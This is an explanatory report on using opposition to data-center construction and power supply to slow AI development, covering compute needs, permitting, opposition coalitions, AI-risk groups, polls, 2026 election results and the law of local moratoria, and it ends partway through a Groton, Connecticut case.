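# Opposing data-center construction and power supply as a way to slow AI development

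## How AI development depends on data centers and electricity

Companies develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) in data centers, which are buildings full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them working. The largest now draw about as much power as a city. As companies have built more data centers across the United States, opposition has grown among residents, electricity customers and climate campaigners. Some AI-risk advocates, who fear advanced AI itself, have joined in because they want to slow the technology, and a county board or utility regulator can refuse a data center. Whether refusals could slow AI depends first on how much an AI developer needs from a data center and on who must approve one before it opens.

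### Compute, training and inference

In AI, "compute" means computing capacity. Developers use it for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model each time someone uses it.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the final training run of a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes around 10^26 operations. If every person on Earth did one operation a second, that would take about 400 million years. Developers shorten the time by running hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). They use many times as much compute on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release as on the final run. At OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run accounted for less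 than a quarter of research spending on compute.

One chatbot reply takes on the order of 100 trillion operations, so about a trillion replies use as much computation as one final training run. The sheer number of replies makes up much of that difference. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly 1 billion in June 2026, and each user can now request much more work. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points to agents, which split a task into many model calls, searches and checks where a chatbot would answer once. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts the median text prompt to Google's Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours and an agent's task that involves extended reasoning at around 50.

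It is uncertain whether training or inference uses more electricity. Our World in Data thinks inference probably does, and notes that training xAI's Grok 4 consumed only about 0.2% of the electricity that AI data centers used in 2025. But that figure compares one company's final training run with AI use worldwide and leaves out experiments, so it is weak evidence. Analysts at S&P Global attribute most of the new capacity that companies plan to build next to training. The split matters less than it seems for anyone trying to block a data center, because the same site can do both. Epoch AI defines an AI data center by its hardware and owner, and counts experiments, training and deployment among its uses, so a zoning board that rejects a data center prevents all three at that site.

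Developers want more compute both to train models and to run them. Larger training runs have produced more capable models, which attract more customers, whose use requires more inference and brings in money for the next run. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* put the growth of training compute for frontier models at around fivefold a year. The energy efficiency of AI hardware is improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but the power needed to train a frontier model has still about doubled each year. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, describes the same pattern in the use of AI. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that power consumption per AI task is falling at a rate without precedent in energy history, but the agency still expects AI-focused data centers to triple their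 electricity use by 2030.

### What a data center contains, and how to count its size

Inside an AI data center, the chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's standard rack for its Blackwell chips holds 72 of them and draws over 100 kilowatts, about the power of 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Air cannot carry away that much heat fast enough, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release it. A substation connects the site to the grid, and rows of diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails. The chips use only about 40% of the electricity. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and power losses.

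The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or, for the largest, gigawatts (GW, a billion watts), because power limits how many chips a site can run more than floor area does. A figure in gigawatts may refer to IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers alone, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes by default that total facility power is 1.2 times IT capacity at the big cloud companies' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere.

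How many chips does a gigawatt of IT capacity run? The formula comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

chips = IT capacity ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

Nvidia rates the Blackwell chip in its 72-chip rack at up to 1,200 watts. Multiplying this by 1.74, to include the ordinary processors, memory and networking in each AI server and the computing equipment outside those servers, gives about 2,090 watts of IT capacity per chip. A gigawatt of IT capacity therefore supports roughly 480,000 chips, or about 6,650 racks. If the gigawatt were total facility power, it would support roughly 340,000 to 400,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT capacity costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works.

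Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate of electricity use, and annual use is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). The American Planning Association (2025) calculates that a 300 MW facility running around the clock would use about 2.6 TWh a year, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes. At that ratio, a 1 GW facility's use would equal that of more than 800,000 homes.

### How a project gets built, and who decides

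Developers first look for land where power is available. Distance from users hardly matters for most AI work, because generating an answer takes far longer than sending it across a continent. Projects therefore cluster near transmission lines, substations and gas supplies, and in states such as Texas that have plenty of gas and lighter regulation. At this stage, only the landowner and the project's funders have to agree.

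The project must then comply with zoning, the local rules on what may be built where. A city council, county board or planning commission makes zoning decisions, depending on the place. The local code may treat a data center as a permitted use, which the owner may build if the plans meet the written standards, or as a special use, which needs its own approval and normally a public hearing. Mondaq's *Navigating state legislation for building and operating data centers* advises developers to find out early which applies, because the classification affects the timetable and the cost. It also affects how much neighbors can do to oppose the project.

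Data centers then need environmental permits, typically for air and water, as well as ordinary building permits. Nearly every large site needs an air permit for its backup diesel generators, and a site that burns gas for its main power supply also needs one for its turbines. State or local agencies issue most of these permits, often under federal law. The federal government's direct role is narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* says that state and local governments typically have jurisdiction over where data centers are built, while some energy infrastructure needs federal approval. Some kinds of power plant, for example, need a permit from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Army Corps of Engineers.

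The site then needs electricity, which usually requires interconnection, the approval and physical work that connect a large user to the grid. The local utility studies the request and builds the connection, while the state's public utility commission approves the utility's rates and the investments it recovers from customers. Federal law leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has authority over interstate transmission, and by May 2026 it was conducting a rulemaking on how very large users connect. A developer who cannot wait for the grid can generate power on site, "behind the meter", usually with gas turbines. The first stage of the project then doesn't depend on the utility, but the developer needs an air permit. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, started on its own gas plant and was to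 connect to the grid later.

Construction and chips come last. Contractors put up a large campus one building at a time, and each building can start operating while the next is still under construction. The chips are the most expensive item and the only one over which local government has no say, because the buyer and the chipmaker arrange the sale between themselves. The buyer is often a cloud company such as Amazon or Oracle, which rents the machines to an AI developer.

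Estimates of how long a data center takes to develop depend on whether they include the time before construction. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) includes the years before ground-breaking and puts the total at 5.3 years for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon and 8.4 years for everyone else. Preconstruction takes up 3 of the 5.3 years and 5.7 of the 8.4, so more than half of the time passes before building starts, while land, zoning, permits and power are still unsettled and the developer would lose the least money from a refusal.

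### The present scale

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest AI data center in operation as of November as the New Carlisle, Indiana, site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of IT capacity. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has about 946 MW, and the Abilene site has about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimated these capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The ranking also depends on the measure used. In the same week, Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity.

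According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. The capacity record rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. At these rates, power multiplies by about 2.3 each year and computing capacity by about 3.3, so computing per watt rises some 40% a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate figure for hardware efficiency. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, probably the largest now under way, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

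No official count of US data-center capacity exists. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, launched pilot surveys of data centers in March 2026 and plans a mandatory national survey, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Data center site selection strategy update* (2026). Until then, the figures come from private trackers, whose estimates for the end of 2025 vary widely. Utility Dive reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted more than 47 GW installed. That included about 16 GW of demand in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and 8.9 GW in the main Texas grid. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives 64.4 GW. Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment and so has an interest in the subject, put the 2025 load at 80 GW, according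 to Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026).

Estimates of data-center power differ partly because of uncertainty. The capacity BloombergNEF counted for 2025 was 16% higher than it had forecast. But much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. S&P Global's number includes cooling, lighting and cryptocurrency mining. Most data centers also have little to do with AI and store things like email, bank records and films. Our World in Data, using IEA figures, attributes only about a third of the world's data-center electricity in 2025 to AI-focused sites. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW worldwide, including cooling and other overhead.

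*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study for the Department of Energy, estimates that US data centers consumed 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average draw of about 22 GW. The report also estimates that data centers use only around half of the grid capacity they reserve, because operators keep so much spare for failures and maintenance. This implies that they had reserved about 44 GW. A claim about how many gigawatts opponents have stopped is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the figure refers to average use or reserved capacity.

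### The strategy as a chain of claims

The argument for opposing data centers to slow AI development consists of five claims, each of which depends on the previous one being true.

1. **Opposition produces restrictions.** Pressure from residents and campaigners leads governments to refuse permits, withhold power or adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on accepting, approving or building a kind of project.
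2. **Restrictions stop capacity.** Data centers that would have opened do not open, or open much later.
3. **Developers do not replace the capacity.** They do not build the same thing in the next county or another country, or power it in some other way.
4. **Less capacity slows frontier AI.** The companies building the most capable models lose compute that they needed, and their next models come later or turn out weaker.
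5. **A slower pace lowers risk.** The extra time makes a catastrophe less likely.

The effect of restricting data centers depends on a chain of steps, and strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restrictions stop 10 GW of data-center capacity and that builders replace 8 GW of it elsewhere. Only 2 GW is lost, and if half of that would have gone to frontier AI companies, they are short by 1 GW. Whether that shortfall delays anything depends on what else those companies are short of, and whether a delay helps depends on what people do with it.

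Most other opponents have a much easier goal. A family that does not want turbines across the road gets what it wants once the project leaves, even if the same building goes up in another state. Someone worried about the AI that the building would run gains nothing if the project only moves.

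## Who opposes data centers and what each group wants

Most people who speak against a data center at a zoning hearing want what that family wants. Other opponents focus on electricity bills, the climate or jobs, and a few want to slow AI development. These groups can oppose the same project and still disagree about what would count as success.

### Residents and electricity customers

On December 1, 2025, residents of Saline, Michigan, rallied against a $7 billion data center on nearby farmland. The project is part of the Stargate program, whose main customer is OpenAI. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that residents complained that DTE Energy, the local utility, was rushing the project through, and that it could raise household rates and harm the water supply. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* describes similar protests by suburban homeowners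 in Festus, Missouri, teenagers and their parents in DeKalb County, Georgia, and conservative farmers in Howell Township, Michigan.

The closest thing to a systematic list of objections comes from Reddit. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) covers 798 posts about data centers, with about 102,000 comments, and used a language model to label each post as for, against or neutral. Posts against outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. Of the opponents' arguments, 42.8% concerned water, power and other scarce resources, 34.2% concerned how officials and developers chose the site, including secrecy, 13% expressed political opposition, and 8% concerned political and corporate accountability. None of these four topics is the danger of AI itself. Reddit users are not a cross-section of the country, and the labeling rules counted any post that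 worried about water, electricity or cost as "against", which probably raised the 42.8% figure.

The second-largest topic suggests that some residents would settle for a more open process. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) takes that view and recommends that legislators and companies use any pause to collect and publish data. Other residents want no data center at all. According to Kolhatkar's *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together*, voters in Monterey Park, California, were the first in the country to pass a permanent ban.

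Ratepayer groups represent people who may live nowhere near the site. A utility that builds power lines or plants for a data center can recover the cost from all its customers, so one county's approval can raise bills across a region. For this reason, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, favors a statewide pause over separate local ones in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*. It cites Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group that wants a statewide moratorium, as an example. Public Citizen, a national consumer organization, told Heatmap that a state or local moratorium would give officials time to set requirements before more projects go ahead.

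Ratepayer groups object to higher electricity bills, a concern that rules could address more directly than those of other opponents. If a large-load tariff (special terms for very big users) charged data centers the full cost of serving them, other customers would have much less to complain about, though utilities may not be able to do this. Such a tariff also wouldn't satisfy every member, since some, like Kerwin Olson, who runs Citizens Action Coalition, also object to the power of technology companies and monopoly utilities.

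### Climate groups, unions and Republicans

Food & Water Watch, a US environmental organization, has done the most to turn local objections into a national demand. Food & Water Watch (2026) argues that data centers are raising demand for fossil fuels and draining water, and it also blames AI for lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation. The climate argument is largely about gas. Common Dreams reports that researchers at Urgewald, a German environmental group, estimate that about 37% of the gas-plant capacity proposed over two years is connected to data centers and AI. Environmental-justice groups in the same campaign, such as GreenLatinos and MediaJustice, object that companies put the pollution in low-income neighborhoods and communities of color, which already have more than their share.

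These groups ask for a moratorium only until adequate rules exist, but their other statements suggest that regulation might not satisfy them. Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, said the question to consider is whether the industry can operate responsibly at all, not how. Many of the organizations that have joined its campaign otherwise work to stop gas pipelines, nuclear plants or incinerators, and they seem very unlikely to accept a data center with its own gas turbines on any terms.

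Two unions whose members don't build data centers, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and National Nurses United, have endorsed the national moratorium bill. The AAUP worries about AI replacing staff, intensifying their work and copying their intellectual property, and it wants workers to have a say in how employers adopt the technology. Construction unions have far more work to lose from a moratorium. The AAUP responds to that conflict by rejecting what it calls a false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight, but an electrician whose next two years of work depend on a project does face that choice.

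Republicans are split. President Trump wants more data centers built faster, but Introl's *The Data Center Moratorium Movement*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, endorsed restrictions within days of Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt. In August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott, then seeking re-election, ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, called for a moratorium in September. Other conservatives see the opposition as a panic. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* compares the movement to the 1970s campaign against the Seabrook nuclear plant.

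No conservative organization helps run the national campaign, so the main evidence of what the populist right wants is what its voters and officeholders do locally. The farmers in Howell Township wanted to stop one particular project. Abbott's freeze would have ended when the audit was finished.

### From one call to a national coalition

Food & Water Watch first called for a nationwide halt in October 2025. Mitch Jones, its policy director, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the idea out of hand. On December 8 the group sent Congress a letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), which more than 230 organizations signed. It asked for a moratorium on approving and building new data centers, citing electricity and water use, climate change, rising bills and job losses. The letter warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs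 but did not mention extinction or loss of control. The signers included Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, Americans for Financial Reform and a long list of local groups, many of which had fought fracking.

Eight days later Sanders, an independent from Vermont, probably became the first member of Congress to endorse a national moratorium. According to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, his reasons then were employment and children's development. Sanders's office added another reason in a statement of February 23, 2026, on a moratorium in Denver. After land, water, electricity and jobs, it listed the fear of some experts that AI could become smarter than humans and escape their control.

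A month later, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presented the bill as a pause in AI development for "the safety of humanity". The bill's text, which his office also published, quotes the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training larger models for six months. It also quotes a later call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Environmentalists had based their demand on concerns about water and power, and the bill added the argument of AI-risk advocates.

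In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Omaar (2026) of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that none of the concerns behind the bill justifies halting construction, and that its sponsors chose the moratorium first and then collected fears to support it. The order of Sanders's statements fits that account, but it fits equally well if he grew more worried about AI over the winter. A policy can also serve several purposes, whichever one its sponsor thought of first.

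On June 11, 2026, Food & Water Watch sent a second letter, backed by more than 520 groups in 48 states according to the text of its announcement, though the headline gives lower figures (*500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The December letter had asked for a halt to all new data centers, but this one covered only "hyperscale" data centers, the very large ones used by big technology companies. The same day, Food & Water Watch launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition, which it runs with seven partners, including Citizens Action Coalition, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and Our Revolution, a progressive political group. According to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026), the North Carolina network had helped pass at least 17 local moratoria, and Citizens Action Coalition had worked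 with communities to stop at least a dozen projects.

The eight organizations on the coordinating committee have a formal alliance, with shared resources and a joint plan. Signing a letter commits a group to much less, and Sanders and DeSantis merely agree on part of a policy. A homeowner and an AI-risk advocate can help pass the same local ban without ever having heard of each other. People who want to slow AI may need only these shared votes, but they have no say over when the other voters stop opposing data centers.

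### What the AI-risk organizations say

No AI-risk organization sits on the coalition's committee, and none of the best-known ones signed the December letter. Two of the absent groups openly argue against a data-center ban or consider it inadequate.

ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence, opposes a US ban on new data centers. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that Chinese developers would carry on regardless, and that other companies would still pursue superintelligence by building abroad or by running better algorithms in existing data centers. Training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, once cost around $43,000 and now costs about $73. Leahy and Alfour also call a domestic ban unilateral disarmament, because the US would give up computing power with military and economic uses in the hope that rivals followed. They want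 an international prohibition that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

Their two objections are in tension. If a ban would reduce US computing power enough to weaken the country militarily, it would probably also slow the American companies trying to build superintelligence. The first objection shows that a ban would fail ControlAI's standard of stopping superintelligence, but it does not show that a ban would fail to delay it. On the page about its US work, ControlAI says it supports neither data-center moratoria nor AI deregulation, because neither deals with extinction risk.

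David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, thinks a moratorium on new data centers does not go far enough. In his op-ed *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), he calls for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on AI development itself. He would enforce it by replacing chips that can train models with chips that can only run approved ones. Unlike Leahy and Alfour, he does not call a data-center moratorium harmful.

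PauseAI wants a pause on the most advanced AI under an international treaty, so a ban in one country would be at most a partial step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, also seeks an international halt. Stop AI broke with PauseAI over tactics. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reports that its founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. Reichstadter's best-known protest was a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. None of the three groups signed the December letter, so they were not formal partners of Food & Water Watch at the time, but the missing signatures are little evidence of how they would respond if a moratorium passed.

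AI-risk advocates have mostly protested at AI companies. In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new British group co-founded by one of the founders of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. The march, a formal partnership between AI-risk advocates and people with other complaints about AI, went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated peak attendance at 300. The next month in San Francisco, nearly 200 people, including PauseAI members, asked Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to stop, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*.

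Environmental campaigners have made some of the moves toward a common program. The campaign group Dream.Org's petition for the Sanders bill, *Congress*, uses the slogan "Pause AI" for a demand about neighborhoods and the environment. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams op-ed from a partner organization of Food & Water Watch, asked Democrats before the midterms to support a ban on superintelligence as well as the moratorium.

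### What the polls measure

Opposition to nearby data centers is high and crosses party lines. In July 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Truth on the Market. A Quinnipiac poll dated September 29 found that 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed one in their community, according to a Common Dreams op-ed. A survey by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found that 70% of respondents opposed new construction near their homes.

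These numbers are larger than the share of Americans who name a specific harm. In 2026 Pew Research Center figures quoted by Koyama and colleagues, 39% said data centers hurt the environment, 38% that they raise home energy costs, and 30% that they lower the quality of life nearby. At most 6% saw a benefit on any of the three. Opposition may have grown between the surveys, or people may dislike having a huge windowless building next door without holding a firm view on specific harms such as its water use. A 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment to data centers and so has an interest in the result, found that 45% expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one.

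Support for a national pause on construction is lower, at 61% in the Heatmap survey. Both Heatmap figures are as reported by Food & Water Watch, which gives neither the question nor the sample size. The Common Dreams op-ed omits the same details for Quinnipiac's September poll. The gap between 70% and 61% may mean little, because small changes in wording can affect answers on a subject that many people have only recently heard of.

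The evidence of public support for slowing AI itself is weaker. Quinnipiac found that 79% of voters put safety ahead of innovation in AI, but people who hold that view may still want AI companies to continue under stricter rules. Krueger cites September polls from the Wall Street Journal and Politico as showing that Americans of all parties favor a pause in AI development. He also says most would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. The only figure he gives is 70%, for Democrats. If he describes the polls accurately, AI-risk advocates have far more public support than the size of their marches suggests. These polls don't measure how many supporters would still want a pause if they had to give something up for it.

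### The November 2026 vote

Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in the November 3 midterm elections, and 40 went against the industry, according to a CNBC count cited by Krueger. Business Standard relays the Guardian's tally of at least 40 jurisdictions in 10 states. At least 14 municipalities in Ohio approved bans or restrictions, eight in Maine approved temporary moratoria, and Emporia, Kansas, banned high-impact data centers. These results overstate how the whole country would vote, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, but they do show that opponents rarely lose once a measure is on the ballot.

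Data centers were also an issue in larger races. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Abbott, who had already ordered a narrower freeze, after promising to stop all data-center approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect residents. Ayotte won re-election in New Hampshire on a platform that included a moratorium. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and told supporters that he did not work for data centers. Democrats did well across the country, so it is difficult to say how much the issue helped in any one race. Investors seem to have thought it mattered. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and Nvidia about 9%, which Business Standard connects to worries about AI spending under the new Congress.

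Krueger thinks voters were objecting to AI as well as to power bills and server farms, and that Congress should respond by pausing AI development. Some politicians agree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda. Sanders, who had introduced a separate bill against superintelligence in September, responded to the results by demanding a national data-center moratorium. In the same post, he mentioned the environment, jobs and humanity's future.

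The simpler reading is that people voted on the ballot question itself, which was whether to allow data centers where they live. The Reddit study supports this reading, since most of the arguments there concerned resources and siting, and so does Hinojosa's promise to protect Texans through state law. The CNBC Voter Poll found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centres" an important or major issue, and that 65% of those voters chose a Democrat for Congress. But the question as reported combines the two subjects, so the results don't separate concern about AI from concern about data centers.

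Both readings can be true, because a voter can worry about her water and about superintelligence, but they predict different behavior. If Krueger is right, a town that gets cheap power and a quiet building will still want AI paused. If the vote was about bills and land, that town will lose interest, and AI-risk advocates will lose its votes. The evidence for bills and land is more direct, since it comes from the arguments opponents make about data centers, while Krueger relies on separate polls about AI. The November votes couldn't show whether he is right, because a town can refuse a building but has no power to pause AI development.

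## How local and state moratoria work

Governments can seldom order a company to stop building a data center, so a moratorium usually withholds something the project needs, such as a zoning approval, an environmental permit, a grid connection or a tax exemption. Its effect depends on which of these the government withholds, because a project that already has it, or can do without it, can continue.

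### Five ways to hold up a project

In most local moratoria, a city council, county board or planning commission votes to accept no new data-center applications for a set period, usually while its staff write new rules. Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day freeze in December 2026, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. OPB (2026) reported that Hillsboro, the first city in Oregon to impose a moratorium, chose 120 days in July. AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*, a policy guide, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to learn about a proposal and respond.

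Freezes also differ in what they cover. In November two neighboring Oklahoma cities extended theirs, according to KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026). Edmond's applies to every data center and runs to the end of June 2027. Oklahoma City's runs to the end of 2027 but applies only to facilities that could draw more than 75 MW, and the city has exempted two projects. An Edmond council member said that no data-center developer had approached the city, so its freeze wasn't blocking any projects when the council extended it. A city's freeze on applications applies only within the city, and it usually doesn't affect projects that already have their approvals.

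In a hold on permits, the agency that issues them, usually a state environmental department, stops deciding applications. A governor can often order this without a vote of the legislature, as New York's did in July 2026. The hold can stop a project that has won local approval but still needs an air or water permit. It doesn't stop a project that already has its permits or needs none from that agency. The hold lasts as long as the order does, which may depend on when officials finish a study.

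A permanent zoning ban changes the local code to prohibit data centers, or those above a certain size, until the code is changed again. A council or commission can adopt one, and in some places voters can do so directly. In September, Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban, according to Strisker's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026), a newsletter on local regulation. Many of the measures that voters approved in November were caps. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that the most common kind limited electrical demand, typically to 25 MW, which allows an ordinary data center but excludes the huge campuses that AI companies want. It adds that rules passed by ballot can last longer than ordinances.

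A utility, the state commission that regulates it, or a governor with influence over that commission can pause grid connections. According to the AI Now Institute, the utility AEP Ohio made no new data-center connections until July 2025. Such a pause covers a whole service area, so it can stop a project that the local town wants. Customers who already have a connection keep it, and a developer who generates power on site may not need one. In EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*, Brian Strawberry, chief economist at the consultancy FMI Corporation, says that a moratorium and a ten-year wait for a connection look the same to a developer.

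Ending tax breaks makes new data centers more expensive but leaves them legal. State legislatures usually grant these breaks and can stop granting them. Garofalo and Adelson report in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* that Ohio, Arizona and Oregon had paused tax breaks for new data centers by June 2026, though Oregon's pause covered only its largest subsidy. Projects that already had the benefit generally keep it.

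### What the law allows

Cities and counties have only the powers their state gives them. Nearly all can regulate land use in some way, but their power to suspend applications for a year is less clear. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), which sets out the arguments a developer can use in court, cites New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota as states with statutes that expressly authorize local moratoria. Oregon's statute limits a first pause of this kind to 120 days, the length Hillsboro chose. Where no statute authorizes moratoria, a town may have to rely on its general power to protect public health and safety, and state courts disagree about how far that power goes.

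Small errors can invalidate a moratorium. Many courts hold that a council cannot suspend an ordinance by passing a resolution, which is a lesser kind of act. A definition of "data center" that is broad enough to include a local business's server room can be challenged as overbroad. But courts give a council more latitude when it makes a rule for the whole town than when it decides one company's application. A judge can overturn the refusal of a single permit if it rests on speculation or neighbors' unsupported complaints instead of evidence in the record. Someone challenging a general ordinance must typically show that it is irrational or unconstitutional, or that the council broke the rules for adopting it.

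The Legal 500 considers a permanent, total ban almost certain to fail in court, because it excludes a lawful use of land. That may be too strong, since The Legal 500 also says that the law varies greatly by state and that few courts have ruled on data centers. A size limit is probably easier to defend than a total ban, because it still allows some data centers.

Developers with projects under way can claim vested rights, which let them finish a project under the rules in force before the change. States differ on when those rights begin. In some, a developer who owns the land and holds a permit still has no claim to compensation until it has spent money on physical work. Data-center developers pay for land, engineering and utility agreements long before they break ground, so a moratorium can stop a project that has already cost a great deal and has little legal protection. Developers who have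 secured their approvals may gain from a moratorium. According to the National Law Review article, existing sites face less competition and can charge higher rents when new ones become harder to open.

The US Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and courts sometimes treat a severe regulation as a taking. The leading case on temporary pauses is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land automatically entitled them to payment. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by 6 votes to 3 and held that judges must weigh the circumstances of each case, including how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably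 have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. The majority accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but declined to set a maximum length.

A data-center developer would find it harder than the Tahoe landowners to show a total loss, because it can usually still sell the land or build a warehouse on it. It might have a stronger claim based on its investment if it had already spent millions on the project. State courts have their own standards and, according to The Legal 500, generally accept moratoria of around 12 months. Oklahoma City's extended freeze is longer. A council that promises to study the issue and then doesn't also risks a judge concluding that it wanted a ban all along.

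State law can also preempt, or override, local rules. In June 2026 a developer sued Eagan, Minnesota, over a city moratorium on large electrical service. The developer argued that only the state's utility commission may regulate electricity demand. If the court agrees, cities in Minnesota could still refuse land-use approval but could not ration power. Other developers sued Hill County, Texas, in May and Urbana, Ohio, in June. A legislature could forbid local moratoria, and Congress could try to override the states.

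### Groton, Connecticut: from a pause to a size limit

Groton, a coastal town in Connecticut, adopted its moratorium in 2022, before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT. In 2021 the state had exempted data centers from sales and property taxes for up to 20 years, and developers soon arrived. In March 2021 a zoning official told one developer that because the town's zoning code didn't mention data centers, the town would treat them as telecommunication facilities, according to CT Examiner's *Groton to Consider Moratorium on Data Center Development* (2022). Such facilities needed only site plan approval, and members of the Planning and Zoning Commission thought this gave them too little control over noise and diesel generators.

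A startup called NE Edge proposed two buildings of 250,000 square feet each near Interstate 95. Residents objected, and in March 2022 the Town Council ended talks with the company about payments to the town. Two weeks later the commission decided to seek a moratorium. The residents who spoke at the public hearing on June 14 supported it, citing air pollution from generators and runoff into the drinking water. The commission approved the moratorium that night, and it took effect on July 15. For a year, the commission could not accept applications for data centers larger than 5,000 square feet.

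The town chose that threshold to avoid covering ordinary computer rooms. CT Examiner's *Groton Approves One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* (2022) reported that an assistant planning director worried a looser definition might prevent the town hall from replacing a server. The moratorium also didn't apply to the City of Groton, a separate jurisdiction, or stop the Town Council from negotiating with developers.

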